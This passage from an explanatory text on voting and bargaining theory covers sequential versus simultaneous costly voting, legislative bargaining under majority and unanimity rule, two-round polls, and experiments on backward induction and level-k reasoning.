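| Cost of voting | Timing | Who votes | Average votes cast | Chance of a correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cents | Simultaneous | Everyone | 3 | 84% |
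| 2 cents | In sequence | The first; the second if she disagrees; the third if they split | 1.75 | 84% |
| 8 cents | Simultaneous | Each with a probability of 11% | 0.32 | 57% |
| 8 cents | In sequence | Only the third | 1 | 75% |

When the cost of voting is low, the sequential vote uses the same information with fewer ballots. If the second member abstains, the third can infer that the second's signal agreed with the first member's vote, so two signals already agree. When the cost is high, the first two members leave the decision to the third, who knows that nobody else will make it. The burden of voting always falls on the first member when the cost is low and on the last when it is high.

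Sequential voting does not keep this advantage in every group. Battaglini found that if the cost is small and the group sets a suitable threshold for passing a proposal, the simultaneous vote has a unique symmetric equilibrium that is better than every equilibrium of the sequential vote. According to Battaglini and colleagues, simultaneous voting should do better when the electorate is large enough.

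### Voting "no" to get a better offer

In the committees above, a member could ignore the cases in which her vote was not decisive. She cannot do this if a defeated proposal leads to another round, because her vote may affect the next proposal even when it does not affect the current one. Piazolo and Vanberg (2024), in *Legislative bargaining with private information*, study this effect under majority and unanimity rule.

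Suppose a proposer has $100 and wants to pass a reform in a group with two other members, the responders. She needs the support of one responder under majority rule and both under unanimity. If there is no agreement, she gets nothing and each responder gets a "breakdown value" that only he knows, which is equally likely to be $10 or $40. The proposer can make two offers, but if the first fails, there is an even chance that the talks end immediately.

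In the second round, a responder has no reason to mislead anyone, so he accepts any offer at least equal to his breakdown value. In the first round, rejecting an offer suggests that his breakdown value is high. The proposer may then have to offer him more under unanimity, because she needs his agreement, but under majority rule she can turn to the other responder instead.

Piazolo and Vanberg find several equilibria after many first offers, because expectations about what a "no" will lead to can be self-fulfilling. They select those in which the first proposal is most likely to pass. With the numbers above, the proposer then makes these offers:

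| Rule | First offers | Response | Chance of no agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | $20 and nothing | The first responder always accepts | 0% |
| Unanimity | $40 and $17.50 | The first always accepts; the second accepts only if his value is $10 | 37.5% |

Under majority rule, the first responder accepts $20 even if breakdown would give him $40. If he refuses, negotiations are equally likely to break down, giving him $40, or to continue to a second round, in which the proposer gives $40 to the other responder and nothing to him. Refusing is therefore also worth $20 on average.

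Under unanimity, the second responder can gain by pretending to have a high value. If he refuses and the talks continue, the proposer offers him $40 and the first responder only $10, which the first accepts half the time. If the second responder's own value is $10, this second round is worth $25 to him on average. Because refusing also carries an even chance of immediate breakdown, it is worth $17.50 overall, so the proposer has to offer him that much.

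If the first responder is paid $40, the second will accept less. If the first would accept only when his value is low, the second might reveal his own low value by voting "yes" and still get no agreement, so he would want $40 to take that risk.

When a second round is more likely after a refusal, the offer falls under majority rule and rises under unanimity. If the chance of a second round is 90%, the majority-rule offer falls from $20 to $4, and the unanimity offer rises from $17.50 to $23.50. Piazolo and Vanberg conclude that unanimity usually makes a breakdown more likely, partly because it rewards responders for acting tough.

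### A poll before the vote

A group can separate revealing information from making the decision by holding a poll first. *The Art of Two-Round Voting* (Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2025) studies a procedure in which a group votes twice on the same two options. The group announces the totals from the first round, but only the second round decides the outcome.

One example is a community considering a restrictive health policy. Everyone wants the policy if an epidemic is dangerous and not otherwise. Each person has a 90% chance of receiving a "high risk" signal if the epidemic is dangerous and a 60% chance if it is not. In a single vote, if everyone voted according to their signal, the policy would usually pass even if the epidemic were not dangerous. With 21 voters, it would pass about 83% of the time in that case.

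Everyone voting according to their own signal is not an equilibrium either. A single vote is decisive only if the other 20 people split ten to ten, which means that ten of them received "low risk" signals. Those ten signals are strong evidence that the epidemic is not dangerous, so a voter with a "high risk" signal should reject the policy.

The poll lets voters report their signals and correct for the bias afterwards. If both levels of danger are equally likely at first, the 21 voters should accept the policy in the second round only if at least 17 of them reported a high risk. They then make the right decision about 95% of the time if the epidemic is dangerous and 96% if it is not.

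The procedure can also handle people whose minds are already made up, who have a reason to vote for their side in the poll whatever their signals. If everyone knows how many such people are on each side, the other voters can allow for them. Han and colleagues give an example with 20 voters, of whom five always accept the policy and six always reject it. With somewhat different signals, the other nine should accept it if it gets at least 11 votes in the poll, because at least six of the nine must then have reported a high risk.

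Voters do not have to calculate the threshold exactly. In a large group, any threshold works if it lies clearly between the totals they would expect in the two situations. For example, they could choose the option that did better in the poll than they had expected.

Han and colleagues use approximate strong Bayes Nash equilibrium, in which no group of voters can gain more than a small amount by changing strategy together. They chose it over perfect Bayesian equilibrium because that concept does not cover joint changes.

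They proved that as the electorate grows and the allowed gain shrinks to zero, every such equilibrium leads almost certainly to the decision that a fully informed majority would make. If the group often made the wrong decision, the voters whose preferences depend on the facts could usually correct it by sharing their signals in the poll and then voting as a bloc. Where other voters' ballots would prevent this, one of the committed sides would also gain by joining the bloc.

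## Experiments on whether people reason backward

Experimenters can tell subjects everyone's payoffs, which real voters may not know. If subjects still depart from the subgame-perfect equilibrium, they may not be looking far enough ahead, may care about fairness, or may doubt that others will reason as the theory assumes.

### What bargainers look at

In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to split a sum of money and a responder accepts or refuses. A refusal leaves both with nothing, so in equilibrium the responder accepts almost any offer. Zwick and Mak recount that in early experiments proposers offered much more than the minimum, and responders often refused offers of less than half. This looks like a concern for fairness, but a one-round game takes so little foresight that the results cannot show how far ahead people look.

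Johnson, Camerer and colleagues (1998), in *Detecting Failures of Backward Induction*, used a three-round game in which two players take turns proposing how to split a sum that shrinks after each refusal. *Cognition and framing in sequential bargaining for gains and losses* (1993) describes a game of the same kind, with sums of $5.00, $2.50 and $1.25. In the last round, player 1 would keep the whole $1.25. In the second round, player 2 therefore has to offer player 1 $1.25 and can keep the other $1.25. So player 1 should open by offering player 2 $1.25 and keeping $3.75.

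A computer display recorded which sums the subjects looked at, in what order and for how long. Without instruction, they did not look at them in the order, or for the time, that backward induction requires. Some played against a program and knew that it would follow the equilibrium strategy:

| Opponent | Average opening offer |
|---|---|
| Another person | $2.11 |
| Program | $1.84 |
| Program, after instruction in backward induction | $1.22 |

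Subjects have no reason to be fair to a program, or to worry that it will make mistakes if they know it will play the equilibrium. Yet replacing the person with such a program closed only about a third of the gap between $2.11 and the equilibrium offer, and instruction closed the rest. Instruction might have worked partly by hinting at what the experimenters expected, but it also changed what subjects looked at, which suggests that they were reasoning differently.

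The version that Johnson and colleagues published in 2002 adds a test in which trained subjects bargained with untrained ones. Offers ended up at about $1.68, halfway between the equilibrium and $2.11. People quickly learned backward induction, but knowing the equilibrium was not enough to reach it with an untrained partner.

### More rounds and more equal splits

When a group decides by majority, a proposer also has to work out which member will accept the smallest share. Agranov, Ali and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining*, with 195 subjects at the University of California, Irvine, and 72 at Caltech, whose students score higher in mathematics. Groups of three divided a sum in games of at most one, two or three rounds. Subjects played each game 15 or 20 times with changing partners, and the figures below come from roughly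 the second half of those games.

One of the three-round games closely followed Baron and Ferejohn's model, in which the first proposer should keep two-thirds. In another, members learned one round in advance who would propose next, which should let the first proposer keep everything. At Irvine, first proposers whose offers passed kept only 41% to 44% on average in the three-round games, and knowing the next proposer made no clear difference.

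In the two-round game, member 1 proposes first and member 2 second. If both proposals fail, members 1 and 2 get 5% each and member 3 gets 90%. Member 1 has to foresee that in the second round, member 2 would buy member 1's vote for 5%, keep 95% and leave member 3 with nothing. Member 3 should therefore accept almost any offer in the first round, even though the 90% makes member 3 look like an expensive partner. At Irvine, however, nearly two-thirds of the offers to a single partner went to member 2.

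The table shows how often proposers who chose a single partner picked the weaker one, and how often accepted first offers split the money equally among all three members or between two. The three-round figures are for games in which members knew the next proposer in advance.

| | One round | Two rounds | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the weaker partner, Caltech | 100% | 88% | 75% |
| Chose the weaker partner, Irvine | 99% | just over a third | 54% |
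| Equal split, Caltech | 22% | about 25% | 52% |
| Equal split, Irvine | 13% | about 48% | 81% |

Agranov and colleagues chose the payoffs so that the shorter games were close to what remains of the three-round game once a player has worked out its later rounds. Someone who reasons backward should therefore play all three games in nearly the same way, and so should someone with a fixed taste for equal splits. The trend in the table fits neither kind of player. In the one-round game, 86% of Caltech proposals offered money to only one partner, and these proposers kept 77% on average, so most of them were willing to exploit a weak partner when they could easily identify one.

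Responders also behaved differently across the games. In the one-round games and the two-round game at Caltech, the fairness of a proposal had no detectable effect on votes. In the three-round games and the two-round game at Irvine, fairer proposals got more support. Given how people voted, splitting the money equally with a weak partner was nearly the best offer a proposer could make.

### Can doubt about others explain equal splits?

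Agranov and colleagues show how a selfish proposer could arrive at an equal split. Suppose she has no idea what a partner will accept and considers every minimum, from nothing up to some limit of at least half, equally likely. If she offers a share x, her chance of success is proportional to x. If she expects a share d after a rejection, a success gains her 1 − x − d. The product

x(1 − x − d)

is largest when x = (1 − d)/2. If she expects nothing after a rejection, she should offer half. If she expects 20%, she should keep 60% and offer 40%.

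But this explanation also requires the proposer to ignore the next round or be pessimistic about it, as Agranov and colleagues assume. If she expected to get the average share, a third of the money, after a rejection, then under the formula she would keep two-thirds. Baron and Ferejohn predict the same share, even though here she knows nothing about what her partner will accept.

Longer games do not always produce more equal results. Agranov and colleagues note that Ken Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton found the opposite in 1985, when they compared one-round and two-round bargaining between two people. Unlike two bargainers, players in the majority game must work out who the weaker partner is, which may be the harder part of that game.

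### Committees that vote in stages

Voting on a fixed agenda also requires foresight, but members have no sum of money to split equally. In the earlier example of a bill and an amendment, members who vote sincerely pass the amendment and end up with the status quo, while members who look ahead pass the original bill.

Eckel and Holt (1989), in *Strategic Voting in Agenda-Controlled Committee Experiments*, had committees vote on a fixed series of two-way choices. Members voted myopically at first, and strategic voting became more common with experience. Keeping each member's preferences the same from one meeting to the next encouraged strategic voting more than telling members how many voters had each set of preferences.

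The second result is informative because a member needs to know the number of voters of each type to work backward. With repetition, she can learn without this calculation. If she has seen the amended bill lose to the status quo at one meeting, she can expect it to lose at the next. This fits the interpretation of subgame-perfect equilibrium in which players learn from experience what follows each history. It gives less reason to expect equilibrium play from a committee that faces a new question each time.

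The shift from myopic to strategic voting also creates a risk for an agenda setter, because the order of votes that gets the setter's preferred outcome from myopic voters may not get it from strategic ones.

Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey tested their predictions about costly voting in an experiment published in 2007. Most of the qualitative predictions held. Voting in sequence made better use of the members' information than voting simultaneously, but early voters bore more of the cost. Subjects departed significantly from the equilibrium strategies under both procedures, so the theory was better at comparing the procedures than at predicting individual votes.

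### Choosing an arbitrator

Arbitration agencies often use a simultaneous procedure called veto-rank, in which both parties strike some names from a list and rank the rest. The remaining candidate with the best combined rank is selected. A party may gain by not striking a candidate whom both sides consider unqualified if it expects the other party to strike that candidate.

De Clippel, Eliaz and Knight proposed a sequential alternative called shortlisting. One party draws up a shortlist of just over half the names, and the other picks from it. Suppose there are five candidates, the shortlist has three names, and the parties have these rankings:

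- Party 1: a, b, c, d, e
- Party 2: c, b, e, a, d

If party 1 lists its three favourites, party 2 picks c. Party 1 should instead list b with a and d, the two candidates party 2 likes least, so that party 2 picks b. In equilibrium, party 1 always gets its favourite among party 2's top three.

De Clippel and colleagues ran experiments with undergraduates and report that the results were consistent with their theoretical predictions about veto-rank and shortlisting. Subjects were untruthful under veto-rank in most cases, and a significant share of this behaviour was strategically motivated. Shortlisting requires much less foresight than three-round bargaining, because the second party only has to pick its favourite and the first only has to predict that choice.

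### Negotiating over a venue

Alternating offers and vetoes can require many more steps of backward reasoning. In the study by Hazon and colleagues, 150 people recruited through university computer science programmes negotiated over seven venues for a company retreat. Each participant knew both parties' rankings and faced ten pairs of rankings. One hundred participants negotiated with each other, and 50 negotiated with a program that followed the equilibrium rules. Nobody knew whether the other party was a person.

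Hazon and colleagues kept 462 negotiations between people after excluding those with unusually fast or slow responses. The equilibrium option won in 57% of them, compared with the 14% expected if venues were picked at random, and it was the most common result for eight of the ten pairs of rankings.

However, the equilibrium option is also a natural compromise, which Rational Compromise always selects, so people could find it without reasoning backward. Three of the ten pairs of rankings allow a sharper test, because Rational Compromise returns two options for them and the equilibrium depends on who opens. In these negotiations, 36% ended with the equilibrium option and 44% with the other compromise. For the other seven pairs, 64% ended with the equilibrium option. This suggests that people were good at finding compromises but made little use of the advantage from opening.

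A manipulator in a team vote is therefore safer with a ballot that leaves only one possible compromise.

For every pair of rankings, more than 60% of people's responses matched the equilibrium rules, but fewer than 20% of their offers did. A party following the rules begins with options that the other will refuse, and two such parties exchange seven offers. People exchanged 2.2 offers on average, often because they proposed a compromise early.

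Some of these shortcuts are also equilibrium moves, as in the earlier six-option example, but others are mistakes. One pair of rankings shows how the program could exploit them:

- Person: Buenos Aires, New York, London, Los Angeles, Tokyo, Rome, Paris
- Program: London, Buenos Aires, Los Angeles, New York, Paris, Tokyo, Rome

The equilibrium outcome is Buenos Aires. The program opens by offering Tokyo, which the person should refuse. About a quarter of the participants then offered Buenos Aires, which the program can refuse and still secure London, a venue it prefers. They should have offered Rome or Paris, to make the program use a refusal on a venue neither party wanted. The outcome was London in 29 of the 47 negotiations with the program and Buenos Aires in only ten, so participants must have made other mistakes too. When two people negotiated using these same rankings, the outcome was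 Buenos Aires in 30 of 46 negotiations.

For seven of the ten pairs of rankings, the program got a significantly better result than people in the same role, by 0.3 to 1.1 places in the ranking. The other three pairs showed no significant difference. Equilibrium strategies have often done badly against people in other negotiation experiments. Hazon and colleagues suggest that the program did well here because people tend to accept the equilibrium result anyway, and their departures from the offering rule usually help the program.

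### Does experience bring people closer to equilibrium?

Defenders of the theory reply that novices are a poor test of it, because people often learn to maximise their own earnings when they have enough time and adequate incentives. Eckel and Holt's committee experiments support this view, and Johnson and colleagues' subjects learned quickly once taught.

But practice alone did not remove the gap in Agranov and colleagues' bargaining games, since their main results come from experienced subjects. In the venue study, people who had played more rounds against the program did not make offers closer to the equilibrium rule. In the experiment reported in *Early or Late Conflict Settlement in a Variety of Games*, participants played eight alternating-offer bargaining games, 48 times in all, and experience had no major effect. Participants did respond strongly to changes in the rules, but the study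 attributes this to norms of fairness and efficiency rather than strategic thinking.

The kind of feedback people get may explain part of the difference. A committee member who votes sincerely and gets a bad result sees which later vote caused it, while a bargainer whose generous offer passes does not find out whether a smaller one would have passed too.

Higher stakes do not guarantee backward induction either. In *High-Stakes Failures of Backward Induction* (2022; journal version 2026), Klein Teeselink, van Dolder and colleagues used more than 40 years of data from the American television show *The Price Is Right*. In every episode, contestants play a sequential game in which they see all earlier moves and could find the best strategy by backward induction.

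### Models with limited reasoning

In level-k models, people reason only a few steps about each other. A level-1 player assumes that the others choose naively, usually at random, and picks the best reply. A level-2 player picks the best reply to level-1 players, and so on. In the related cognitive hierarchy model, each player expects the others to be a mixture of all the lower levels.

*Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* (Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri, 2013) reviews evidence from games in which people guess a number from 0 to 100 and whoever comes closest to a target, such as two-thirds of the average guess, wins. The equilibrium guess is 0. A level-1 player expects an average of 50 and guesses about 33, and a level-2 player guesses about 22. In one experiment, the guesses of more than 7,500 newspaper readers clustered near these numbers.

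In the three-member amendment vote, the model's prediction depends on the members' level. A level-1 member treats the second vote as random, so she votes sincerely in the first. If all three members do this, the status quo wins. A level-2 member expects the others to vote sincerely and sees that the amended bill would lose to the status quo. If all three are at level 2, the original bill passes, as in equilibrium. With another stage, members might need to be at level 3 to reach the equilibrium outcome, because they would have to foresee strategic votes in the middle stage. Subgame-perfect equilibrium does not distinguish between short and long agendas in this way.

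Crawford and colleagues find that most people reason at level 1 or 2, and perhaps some at level 3. They think people stop there mainly because people do not expect others to reason further, though they call the evidence inconclusive. Johnson and colleagues' results point to limited calculation instead, because their uninstructed subjects offered the program far too much even though they knew it would play the equilibrium.

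In Meir and colleagues' local-dominance model, voters don't reason about other people's reasoning. A voter looks at a rough forecast of the result, such as a poll, and treats all vote totals close to it as possible, without giving them probabilities. She abandons a candidate if voting for another one would be no worse for her in any of these cases and better in some.

Suppose a plurality poll of 100 voters gives a 45 votes, b 40 and c 15, and each total could be off by up to three. A tie between a and b is possible, but c cannot win, so supporters of c switch to whichever of a and b they prefer. If the totals were known exactly, these voters could all stay with c in a Nash equilibrium, because none of them could change the result alone. Meir and colleagues found in simulations that voters who switch in this way quickly reach a stable result, tend to concentrate their votes on two candidates,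 and usually elect a better winner than truthful voters do.

The local-dominance model differs most from subgame-perfect equilibrium when people vote one at a time. In equilibrium, a voter may support the candidate she likes least to put pressure on later voters, as in the seven-voter example. A local-dominance voter who starts with her favourite never does this, because she considers how her ballot could change the totals but not how it could change later ballots. An experiment with sequential plurality votes could therefore test the two models against each other.
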